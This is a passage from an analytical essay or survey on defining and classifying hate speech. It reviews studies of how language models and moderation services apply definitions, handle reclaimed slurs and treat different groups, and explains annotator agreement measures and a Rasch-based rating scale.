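A model that reads the definition when it makes a judgment avoids some of these problems, provided it follows the definition. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested how much the definition matters in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. They collected 20 definitions (13 from academic work, three from platforms, two from official documents and two written by chatbots) and broke them down into 14 elements.

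Four of the elements appear in almost every definition: a form of communication, a target, some problematic content, and a characteristic for which the speaker attacks the target. Another four add detail to these, such as a list of protected characteristics. The remaining six are consequences for society, consequences for individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to law. Harm and incitement therefore mostly fall under consequences, which are optional. The basic definition refers instead to "malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual", which no classifier can observe directly.

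Melis and colleagues combined the elements into 17 definitions with standardised wording. They gave these to three fairly small language models (Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5) and asked them whether texts were hate speech. They also tested the models with each dataset's own definition and with no definition. They used three sets of 3,901 texts, about 68 percent of them hateful. One was HateCheck, and another came from Learning from the Worst, the same project as the Dynamically Generated dataset, in which people helped to create difficult examples. The third came from the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus of real social media posts.

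The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts.

| Texts | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 84.82 | 76.72 | 80.14 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 78.57 | 75.10 | 81.69 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 72.18 | 75.95 | 76.29 |
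| Learning from the Worst | Llama 3 | 72.07 | 73.86 | 74.24 |
| Learning from the Worst | Mistral | 56.05 | 53.83 | 62.17 |
| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5 | 60.99 | 62.43 | 64.19 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3 | 75.94 | 74.17 | 74.67 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 79.12 | 77.10 | 78.22 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 74.21 | 74.79 | 75.54 |

The effect of a definition depended on the model. Flan-T5 always did better with a definition. Mistral gained most from added details, such as a warning that hate speech can be implicit. Llama 3 did best with no definition on two of the three sets. Melis and colleagues suspect that its training data included HateCheck, in which case it may have partly relied on memorized answers. The last column makes the definitions look slightly better than they are, because it takes the highest of 17 scores.

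Adding a sentence about consequences, which brings in harm and incitement, also affected the models differently. When the definition already listed protected characteristics, this sentence lowered Llama 3's score on all three sets and raised Flan-T5's slightly on all three. The changes were at most about two points. Wording alone can matter as much. The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus's own definition has the same elements as the basic one, but Llama 3 scored 74.17 with the corpus's definition and 70.72 with the basic one. It is therefore hard to tell whether a small change in score came from a new clause's meaning or its wording.

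Some clauses did seem to have their intended effect. Without a definition, Mistral misjudged 34.81 percent of the HateCheck sentences that look hateful but are not. With a definition that included an exception for merely offensive content, it misjudged 23.26 percent. With a clause about implicit hate in place of the exception, it misjudged 28.36 percent, still fewer than without a definition, so the exception probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

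Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions from over 100 cultures in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*. Of these, 278 are platform policies, mostly the same texts in different languages, and the real cultural differences come mainly from the laws. Researchers often borrow a definition from elsewhere, even when it does not suit the place they are studying. A Levantine Arabic dataset, for example, uses a definition from an American encyclopedia, which covers gender and sexual orientation, although the relevant laws of Syria, Jordan and Israel do not mention them.

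Korre and colleagues then tested three definitions on 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of them hateful. Llama 3 had an F1 score of 0.78 with a detailed definition from the Macedonian Wikipedia and no more than 0.70 with the other two, one of which was the dataset's own. Mistral did worst with the detailed definition. Changing the definition altered Llama 3's classification of only about a tenth of the posts. Some of those changes may reflect refusals to answer, which the researchers counted as "not hateful", rather than different judgments. Llama 3 refused in 5 percent of cases with a short dictionary definition and 1 percent with the detailed one.

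They concluded that the models relied more on what they had learned in training than on the definition in the prompt. In one example, a post compared communism to an infection. The dataset labelled it hateful, and the detailed definition covered political views, but Llama 3 classified it as not hateful. This is weak evidence that the model ignored the definition, because a person applying the same definition could decide that the post attacked an ideology, not its supporters.

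### Are the models at fault, or the labels?

If a better definition hardly improves the score, the model may be unable to apply it, or may still be relying on the idea of hate speech it learned in training. The benchmark's labels may also follow a different definition from the one in the prompt. Suppose the prompt's definition excludes attacks on men, but annotators labelled 50 such attacks as hateful in a set of 1,000 texts. A model that followed the definition perfectly would be scored correct on 950 texts, while one that ignored it and labelled every text as the annotators did would be scored correct on all 1,000.

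In the study by Melis and colleagues, a dataset's own definition never gave the best overall results. Faulty labels could explain this, but so could a model that did not use the definitions, and there is some evidence for each explanation. Khurana and colleagues found contradictory labels in the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, which Melis and colleagues also used. But Llama 3 misclassified 93.75 percent of the HateCheck sentences that condemn hate speech, such as one calling people who say "I hate gay people" bigots. The labels there are surely right, since hardly any definition would count that sentence as hate speech, so the model seems to have reacted to the quoted words.

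A better test would change one clause of the definition and check whether the right verdicts change. For example, researchers could give a model a definition that protects dominant groups and then one that does not. The model should change its verdicts on insults to men but not on insults to women. The labels that Khurana and colleagues added to HateCheck would make this fairly easy, because they show which sentences attack a dominant group. A model could not pass by agreeing with a fixed set of annotators, because the correct answers would change with the definition.

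Newer models may well do better, since Melis and Korre both tested small models from 2024 or earlier. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents models trained to apply user-supplied rules. The rules and their labels vary from case to case, so the models cannot rely on a fixed list of categories. The 4-billion-parameter version reached 89.30 percent accuracy on one benchmark and 71.82 percent on another. But these models judge the behaviour of AI agents, and "do not delete files without permission" is probably an easier rule to apply than "do not demean people". The results show that a small model can learn to follow supplied rules fairly well, but not that it would follow a hate speech rule that conflicted with its training.

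### Can a classifier apply a legal test?

A developer can put a law into the prompt like any other policy. Korre and colleagues did this with definitions from Syrian, Israeli and Jordanian law. Llama 3 scored 0.74 with both the Syrian and the Israeli definitions, although the Syrian one mentions only race. It scored 0.32 with the American encyclopedia definition. These scores measure agreement with annotators who were not judging whether posts were illegal, so they do not show that the model can apply Syrian or Israeli law.

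To turn a legal test into a classification task, a developer would have to split it into separate questions. For the EU's Framework Decision, these would include whether the text is about a group the Decision lists, whether it incites violence or hatred, whether the speaker acted intentionally and whether the speech was public. The first is usually easy to answer from the text, once the developer has the right list. Khurana and colleagues point out that a classifier based on Belgian law might need to cover groups defined by language, which other countries' laws may not protect. Whether sentence B incites hatred is harder to answer, but a model can attempt it. The text alone seldom shows what the speaker intended or who received it.

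A policy-conditioned classifier has an advantage here because the developer can add facts about the speaker and the audience to the prompt. It can also give reasons for its decision, rather than only a score such as 0.62. Courts may need such reasons. In Germany, for instance, they must explain why they reject an innocent reading of ambiguous words before they convict. But OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of its classifier gpt-oss-safeguard may contain invented material or fail to reflect the policy it received. A lawyer could use this reasoning to find posts worth examining, but would still have to check it against the law and the facts.

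## Does it matter who speaks and who is targeted?

On some views of hate speech, the same words are an attack from one speaker and a joke from another, but a classifier seldom has information about who wrote the text. Some writers also think the label should depend on whether the text attacks a dominant or a vulnerable group.

### Should a rule protect dominant groups?

Mari Matsuda (1989) argued in *Public Response to Racist Speech* that governments should punish racist speech through criminal and administrative law, but only when it targets historically subordinated groups. In her view, racist propaganda from groups like the Ku Klux Klan denies people security and liberty in their daily lives. A Black man who calls a white man a "white devil" may hurt his feelings, but the insult has no comparable history of persecution behind it.

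Public reactions to slurs fit this view. Henry, Butler and Brandt (2014) observe that slurs against white people cause relatively few public controversies, and suggest that the target group's status may explain this. The philosopher Chris Hom makes status part of what a slur means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a slur takes its derogatory content from the racist beliefs and practices that support it, and that "cracker" is milder than the n-word because it has much less of that support. The philosopher Robin Jeshion thinks that slurs express contempt for people because of their group, and that history and social circumstances help explain why some offend more than others. If she is right, a slur does the same kind of wrong to a white target as to a Black one, though usually less of it.

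Most laws and AI rules protect every race, religion and sex alike, as in OpenAI's example about camps for Christians. One good reason is that a group's status can be hard to determine. In Rwanda, the Tutsi had been the favoured elite for much of the colonial period, so a rule that protected only historically subordinated groups might have protected the Hutu instead. Matsuda's defenders can reply that the rule should protect whoever is vulnerable now, which in 1994 plainly meant the Tutsi, though the Rwandan government would have disagreed.

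The main objection to protecting all groups equally is that majorities usually control the police and the courts, and may use an even-handed law mostly against angry minorities. This does happen, but Matsuda's proposal to protect only subordinated groups would be a weak safeguard, because the same officials would decide which groups qualified.

Some philosophers defend the limit by arguing that members of oppressed groups lack the authority to lower anyone's standing. In *Hateful Counterspeech*, Lepoutre replies that the same argument would apply to a poor white man with no position in society, yet his racist abuse can still do serious harm. Maitra's explanation is that bystanders can lend him authority, and Lepoutre argues that explanations like this apply just as well to a member of an oppressed group who abuses someone from a dominant one. *Reverse hate speech pragmatics and the authority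 problem* (2026) takes up the same question and points out that philosophers working on speakers' authority had considered only attacks by members of oppressor groups.

Lepoutre still thinks there is an important moral difference between the two kinds of speech, and this seems right. But recognizing that difference doesn't require a rule that leaves dominant groups unprotected. A platform could forbid attacks on any race and treat the target's vulnerability as a reason for a heavier penalty, because the likely harm is greater.

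### One slur under three rules

Members of a group reclaim a slur when they use it among themselves to express pride or friendship. The simplest case is sentence F, in which a member of the group calls himself by the slur.

A rule that bans slurs as words also bans quoting them. The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore come close to such a rule in their theory that slurs are prohibited words and that the prohibition covers even quotation. Elisabeth Camp objects that people can often report another person's slur without sharing the contempt. Reclaimed slurs raise a similar difficulty, since a man who uses one with pride is not expressing contempt for himself.

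A rule based on intention permits sentence F if the speaker means it proudly or affectionately. The speaker's membership in the group is not enough, because a gay man can use a homophobic slur to sneer at another gay man. Whoever applies the rule therefore has to consider how the speaker uses the word as well as who he is.

Under a rule about effects, the same remark can be judged differently in different places. If the man says the word at dinner with friends, they may laugh, while a stranger at the next table who doesn't know that he is gay may feel threatened. The philosopher Renée Bolinger distinguishes offence that a remark warrants from offence that it is rational to take. If a foreigner uses a slur without knowing that it is one, the target may be rational to take offence even though the remark did not warrant it. The stranger in the restaurant is in much the same position. A rule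 that counts only warranted offence would excuse sentence F there, but one that counts any reasonable reaction might not.

### Can AI systems recognise a reclaimed slur?

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this on 300 English social media posts. A third contained the n-word, a third the f-word for gay men and a third the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Chance and Chang compared the majority label with the classifications from four general language models, four moderation models and Perspective API, an older Google classifier.

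Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and they did best on the b-word. On the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the highest was 0.04. Chance and Chang describe the results as "at or below chance", which is fair for the n-word but too harsh for a system that reached 0.30 overall.

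Accuracy was poor too. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been about 59 percent accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only with a longer prompt that defined the two uses. The moderation model's result needs checking, because Chance and Chang report written explanations from it, while OpenAI's documentation says it returns scores. WildGuard, another moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its makers designed it mainly for chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

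The people and the models were also answering slightly different questions. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not mention this, so a model's label could differ from theirs simply because it treated the author as an outsider. The longer prompt added both this assumption and the definitions. It improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model, but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions cannot supply the judgment this task needs. However, their experiment cannot separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of telling the model who was speaking. A prompt that added only the assumption about the author could easily test this.

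Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the gain came from the model becoming more lenient overall. Chance and Chang think the whole gain came from this leniency, but the larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the model may also have become slightly better at telling the two apart.

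Many of the posts may have no single right label. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, found that labels from community members alone were not reliable enough to determine how a slur was being used. Chance and Chang treated the majority label as correct, so a system was marked wrong if its answer matched only two of five annotators.

These problems make the overall scores hard to interpret. But the researchers followed the same procedure for all three slurs, and the systems still did worst on the n-word. With the basic prompt, the models mentioned LGBTQ people when they explained reclaimed uses of the f-word, but for the n-word they referred only to "communities" in general.

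### Dialect and the names of groups

Classifiers can wrongly flag what Black speakers write as hate speech. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, were correlated with hate speech labels in the data used to train classifiers. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of hate, even in a friendly message.

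Commercial services still made this mistake in 2024. That year, for *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to Perspective API and to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two of the researchers examined 928 texts that the services had flagged as hateful but the dataset labelled harmless. Depending on the service, dialect accounted for 1 to 7 percent of these errors, reclaimed slurs for 0 to 10 percent, and neutral sentences that named a group for 6 to 27 percent.

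These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service misjudges African American English. If only 20 texts in a dataset of 10,000 were in that dialect, a service could get all 20 wrong and dialect would still explain few of its mistakes. The dataset labels are also sometimes wrong. The researchers thought 2 to 13 percent of the texts labeled harmless were hateful.

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jews. Only half of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. To isolate the effect of the name, Hartmann and colleagues swapped one group's name for another's in the same sentence. On average, a sentence's hate score was 0.24 higher with "gay" than with the matching word for the dominant group. Most names for Latin Americans, however, produced slightly lower scores than the word for white people.

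Training data probably explains much of this, as it may for the word "white" in the classifiers that Khurana and colleagues tested. In one dataset that Hartmann and colleagues used, 85 percent of the sentences containing a neutral name for a marginalised group were hateful.

### The same sentence about 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built over 1.3 million sentences from templates and had seven systems score them. A typical sentence began with "All" or "Some", named one of 125 groups and added one of 55 hateful phrases, sometimes with a call to act. They used the same phrases for every group, so a system's average scores for two groups could differ only because of the groups' names. The table shows the averages for two groups on a scale from 0 to 1.

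| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 |

A website that switched from Mistral's service to OpenAI's would therefore become much more tolerant of abuse against "woke people" without changing its own rules. Fasching and Lelkes see such differences as a sign of uneven protection, but OpenAI's lower score for "woke people" fits its definition of hate, which covers religion and does not list political opinion. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition because they wanted to see what each model treated as hate speech. The results show that the models differed in what they treated as hate speech, but not that any of them failed to follow a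 rule.

Some of the sentences combined a slur with praise, in the form "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude behaved almost as if it were applying a rule about words, while OpenAI's service seemed to respond to the friendly tone of the whole sentence. Which of them was right depends partly on the speaker, because a Black comedian might say such a sentence warmly, but it would probably be an insult from a white stranger.

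Researchers can measure unequal treatment without taking a view on what hate speech is, but they need one to call the inequality an error. This hardly matters for harmless sentences, since almost everyone agrees that "my neighbour is gay" should score no higher than "my neighbour is straight". People disagree more about hateful sentences. Fasching and Lelkes recommend consistent standards across groups, so they would fault a system that scored an insult to white people lower than the same insult to Black people. Matsuda would consider the lower score correct. Chance and Chang assume that the majority view within a community should decide whether a slur is reclaimed.

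### Can a classifier apply a rule about a speaker it cannot identify?

A classifier that receives only the text can't strictly apply a rule that permits a slur just from members of the group. At best, it can look for signs of membership. "Thirty years a proud [slur]" contains such a sign, but "Love you, [slur]" could come from a friend or a bully. A bigot who knows the rule can also pretend to belong to the group.

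The platform could give the classifier details such as the sender, the receiver and the topic, and Hartmann and colleagues suggest research on whether these would prevent mistakes. But a platform that recorded its users' race or sexuality for this purpose would create a list that a hostile government or a blackmailer could use against them. Guessing these traits from what people post would be less reliable and almost as intrusive.

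Knowing where a post appeared is safer than knowing who wrote it, and may be nearly as useful. If 95 percent of the uses of a slur are friendly in a forum for gay men, but only 20 percent are friendly under news stories about gay marriage, the classifier should be much less likely to flag an ambiguous post in the forum. These percentages are invented, but a platform could estimate real ones by asking gay users to label a sample of posts from each place.

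Chance and Chang suggest sending cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers. This would help only if reviewers saw more than the classifier did, such as the rest of the conversation. A reviewer who sees only "Love you, [slur]" also has to guess the speaker's identity.

If a user wants a comic monologue in which he uses a slur about himself, an AI assistant can at least ask whether he belongs to the group the slur targets, but it cannot check his answer. He would gain little by lying, because he could easily add the word himself.

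## What were annotators asked, and how far did they agree?

How an annotator labels a remark like "Love you, [slur]" depends on the instructions, and annotators for the best-known datasets worked from very different ones.

### Five sets of instructions

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 16,914 tweets using an 11-point checklist. Khurana and colleagues list this dataset under "Talat and Hovy". The checklist was derived partly from critical race theory, by negating a list of the privileges of being white, and partly from common sense. A tweet counted as hate speech if it met any one point, such as using a sexist or racial slur, negatively stereotyping a minority, criticising a minority without a well-founded argument, or supporting a hashtag such as #BanIslam. Six of the 11 points mention minorities, so the checklist mainly protects vulnerable groups.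 It also gives some weight to truth, since well-founded criticism may pass, but the annotator has to decide what is well founded.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, thought that earlier researchers, including Waseem and Hovy, had confused hate speech with offensive language. They asked online workers to sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language that was not hate speech, and neither. Their definition of hate speech covered language that expresses hatred towards a group or is "intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" its members. They told the workers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. Under this definition the speaker's intention matters, although the workers could only guess at it from the tweet.

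Sexist tweets are labelled very differently in the two datasets. About 63 percent of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled racist or sexist were sexist. Davidson's workers mostly labelled sexist tweets "offensive" and kept "hate speech" for racist and homophobic ones. Davidson's written definition does not exempt insults to women, so the workers must have made that distinction themselves.

Five annotators labelled each tweet in Founta and colleagues' 2018 dataset of abusive tweets. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Founta's team wrote detailed definitions of each category and revised the categories to increase agreement, but did not share comprehensive guidelines. Revising the categories in this way partly decides whose reading counts, because the categories come to depend on which distinctions ordinary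 observers can draw consistently.

The Gab Hate Corpus contains 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues based its labels on law, earlier coding schemes, psychology and sociology (*Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, 2022). *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) summarises the corpus's definition as covering language that dehumanises, attacks human dignity, derogates, incites violence or supports a hateful ideology such as white supremacy. The dignity clause resembles the one in German law, but an annotator who applied "derogates" would label as hateful many posts that a German court would allow.

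The Gab annotators used separate labels for human degradation and calls for violence, so a researcher could train one classifier on a roughly dignity-based conception of hate speech and another on an incitement-based one. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) merged the two into a single "hate" label. A classifier trained on the merged label cannot learn to distinguish degradation from calls for violence.

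The fifth dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, which protects dominant groups too, replaces the single question with ten ratings.

Researchers still use Measuring Hate Speech. Melis and colleagues tested language models on it in 2025, and *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reanalysed 44,813 of its annotation records. The three Twitter datasets are now mainly of historical interest. Khurana and colleagues used them in 2024, but only to check what classifiers learn from them. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) has categories much like those of the Gab corpus and includes a scheme for finding hateful rhetoric in the output of generative AI. Evaluators using the scheme consider both the intention they perceive in the language and whether an audience understood it as a call to violence, and they may have to choose between the two when they conflict.

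The next table applies three sets of instructions to three of the test sentences. The entries are interpretations, not labels that annotators gave.

| Instructions | C: a group is inherently inferior | E: a true crime statistic | F: a slur the speaker uses of himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Hateful if the group is a minority | Depends on whether the annotator sees a negative stereotype or a well-founded argument | Hateful, because it contains a slur |
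| Davidson | Hateful if it expresses hatred or aims to insult | Hateful only if the annotator infers hatred or an intention to insult | Offensive at most |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Hateful as an attack on dignity | Hateful only if the annotator thinks it derogates the group | Probably not hateful |

### Raw agreement and chance

Researchers usually judge labels by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label, corrected for chance. Suppose Anna and Ben each label ten posts. Both mark the first as hateful, only Anna marks the second, only Ben marks the third, and neither marks the other seven. They agree on eight of the ten posts, so their raw agreement is 80 percent.

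That sounds good, but most of it could be luck. Each of them marked two posts in ten. If they had chosen those posts at random, the probability that both would mark a given post is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that neither would is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would therefore agree 68 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

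If Anna and Ben had instead marked the same four posts, left another four unmarked, and each marked a different one of the last two, raw agreement would still be 80 percent. But each would have marked half the posts, so chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.6. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare, as "hateful" usually is. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for ratings on a scale.

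An overall score can overstate how far annotators agreed, as it seems to in Davidson's dataset. The company that supplied the workers reported an agreement score of 92 percent, but Davidson and colleagues do not explain how the company calculated it. Their other figures imply that the workers were unanimous on only about two-thirds of the tweets. A majority chose "hate speech" for 5 percent of the tweets, and everyone chose it for 1.3 percent, so when most workers chose that label, at least one usually disagreed.

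Waseem and Hovy report a high kappa of 0.84, but they labelled the tweets themselves and then asked an outsider, a 25-year-old gender studies student, to review their labels. A reviewer who is unsure may leave an existing label alone, so the figure probably overstates how well two people would agree if they labelled the tweets independently. Most of the disagreements were about sexism, and nearly all her changes were to "neither". For example, she did not label as sexist a tweet in which a viewer of the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules* called some lemon tarts horrible, though Waseem and Hovy had.

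### Does a definition make people agree?

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested how far annotators agreed on German tweets about refugees. They searched for ten hashtags in early 2016, including #RefugeesNotWelcome, and kept 541 tweets. Pairs of researchers who knew the existing definitions labelled the tweets first, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.38.

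For the main study, 56 people judged 20 of the tweets in an online survey. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above each tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Both groups were asked whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions. The usual minimum is 0.80, or about 0.66 when some uncertainty is acceptable. Showing people the definition did not consistently raise alpha.

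Later researchers have nevertheless cited this study for the opposite result. Melis and colleagues, for example, cite it as work on how definitions make answers more consistent among annotators. The confusion may come from another finding. People who saw the definition were more likely to give the same answer about hate speech and about banning, and did so in all but 18 of 500 cases, but they agreed with one another no better than the other group did. They also wanted to ban 32.6 percent of the tweets, compared with 17.6 percent in the other group.

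Ross and colleagues take this as a sign that people partly adopted the definition as their own opinion. A simpler possibility is that Twitter's definition stated what Twitter banned, so participants who thought a tweet met it had little reason to answer the next question differently.

Unsurprisingly, the definition failed to produce agreement. It forbade users to "directly attack" people on the basis of listed characteristics, without saying what an attack was. The list included national origin and religion but not refugee status, so participants had to decide for themselves whether it covered refugees. With 20 tweets and 56 people, the study could also have missed a small improvement in agreement. It is good evidence that a short definition is not enough to produce agreement, but it did not test a long one.

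Röttger and colleagues, who tested a long set of instructions, distinguish two kinds of annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers want each person's own opinion, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they want everyone to apply the same written rule, as a platform does when it trains moderators. (In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's guidelines for moderators.) Röttger and colleagues think either kind can be useful, but that a dataset between the two records neither a range of opinions nor a consistent rule. They put Waseem and Hovy's and Davidson's datasets in this category, partly because instructions about "problematic" hashtags and a speaker's intention leave so much to the annotator's judgment.

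To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people living in the UK to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. They gave every group the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset, choosing only tweets on which the original workers had split two to one.

| Group | What annotators saw | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.90% | 0.20 |
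| Prescriptive | A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group read a definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. They agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did, and disagreement in both groups tended to be about the same posts. This fits the result for refugees. Detailed guidelines increased agreement substantially, and the wording of the question cannot explain the increase because the control group answered the same question. The experiment does not show which parts of the guidelines helped. One clear instruction about slurs might account for much of the increase.

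*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually record a label but not the guideline they relied on. Most researchers therefore cannot tell from their own data why annotators chose a label. Suppose two people mark the same sentence as hateful under Waseem and Hovy's checklist, one because it attacks a minority and the other because it stereotypes one. They appear to agree, but if the researchers later drop the guideline on stereotypes, they will not know which labels to reconsider. Asking annotators to record the guideline they used would take longer, but it would reveal these disagreements.

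In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) argue that people set different thresholds for the term "hate speech", and propose asking annotators a series of narrower questions that leave it out. In a pilot test, their scheme appeared to produce higher agreement than a yes-or-no label for hate speech.

### Ten ratings on one scale

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) created Measuring Hate Speech to rate how hateful a comment is on a scale, like temperature, rather than just whether it is hateful. This Kennedy is not the one who led the Gab study. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* describes how they collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and recruited 11,143 American online workers to rate them.

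*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) lists the ten items that workers rated: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior or superior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends a group, and the old question of whether it is hate speech.

A statistical model combines the ratings in much the way that an examination board might allow for hard questions and strict examiners. For any two neighbouring ratings, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", it assumes that

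log (probability of the higher rating ÷ probability of the lower) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment and δ is the difficulty of the item. Genocide is a difficult item because few comments go that far. The annotator's severity is α, and a severe annotator is less likely to give a hateful rating. The last term, τ, allows some steps between ratings to be larger than others.

Suppose a comment has a θ of 1, the item has a δ of 0.5, and τ is 0. For an annotator whose severity is −1, the right-hand side is 1.5, so if she chooses one of the two ratings, she will choose the higher one 82 percent of the time. For an annotator whose severity is 1, the right-hand side is −0.5, and the figure falls to 38 percent. These two people will often disagree, but their disagreement does not count as an error in the model, because both answers fit the same value of θ.

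To estimate severity, the researchers had to compare workers who had mostly read different comments. Each worker rated 26 comments, six of them from a small reference set. The other 20 overlapped with other workers' batches, so that each comment had about four ratings and chains of shared comments linked all the workers.

The resulting scores had a reliability of 94 percent, which Kennedy and colleagues say is enough to separate five or six bands of hatefulness. They had proposed eight levels, from supportive speech to calls for genocide. An earlier version, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), gives scores for some examples. A threat to hang a Black person scored 2.55, and a demand to deport or kill everyone from an Asian group in Los Angeles scored 2.69, so the top two levels are hardly distinct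 in that version. An insult telling an "immigrant" to learn the language scored 1.18.

A single scale would let a platform delete comments above one score and restrict the reach of those above a lower score. But the method relies on two large assumptions.

The first assumption is that the ten items measure more or less one thing. They all rise together, but the correlations between pairs of items range from 0.31, which is weak, to 0.93. The order of the levels is also open to dispute. Kennedy and colleagues put violence above dehumanisation because they see the milder kinds of hate speech as steps towards genocide, a view close to the incitement-based conception. Someone who holds the dignity-based conception might think that a calm, widely read claim that a group is inferior is worse than one person's threat, and could not express that view by choosing a different threshold.

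The second assumption is that each annotator has one level of severity. The formula has no term for an annotator who is strict about insults to Muslims but lenient about insults to Christians, or for one who thinks attacks on men never count. These annotators reject one of the contested premises rather than applying a higher or lower threshold overall, but the model can only average their answers into a single number. That is a serious limitation if disagreements follow annotators' identity or politics.

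The researchers also removed annotators who worked too fast, missed obvious target groups, or gave answers much more or less random than the model predicted. After these and other checks, 8,472 of the 11,143 annotators remained. Many of those removed were probably careless, but someone with a consistent and unusual view of hate speech could also give answers that seem random, because the model doesn't account for that view.

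### Agreeing on a mistaken rule

In the 2020 version of their paper, Kennedy and colleagues claimed that their method removed annotators' bias and so made agreement statistics unnecessary as a check on quality. The method can correct for differences between annotators, but not for a bias they all share. Adding 1 to every comment's θ and every annotator's α would not change the difference between them, so the formula would predict the same ratings. The data therefore cannot show whether the whole group is too severe. In their revised version, Kennedy and colleagues accept that annotators can agree reliably on a biased assessment.

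Annotators can have a high kappa even when their guidelines are bad. If guidelines told them to mark every post containing the word "Arab" as hateful, they would agree almost perfectly, and the labels would be useless. Röttger's kappa of 0.78 is good evidence that people could follow the guidelines. But guidelines that gave the opposite answer about, say, insults to dominant groups might score just as well, so deciding which rule is better requires comparing the reasons for each.

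Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone did the work badly. If 20 people split evenly over whether sentence E is hateful, a company training moderators has a problem with its guidelines, but a researcher studying what people think of crime statistics has learned that opinion is divided. She still needs to find out who was on each side.

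## Who disagrees, and about which premises?

Several research teams have tried to identify the two sides of the disagreement by asking annotators about themselves as well as the posts. If annotators who label a post differently also differ in some belief, that belief may explain their disagreement and indicate which premise they dispute. Such links are fairly easy to find, but inferring the disputed premise from them is much less certain.

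### Attitudes to free speech and racism

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as "Where is white history month?" The participants also answered questionnaires about their attitudes. The table shows how strongly each attitude was associated with rating the anti-Black posts as racist, on a scale from −1 to 1.

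| Annotator's attitude | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
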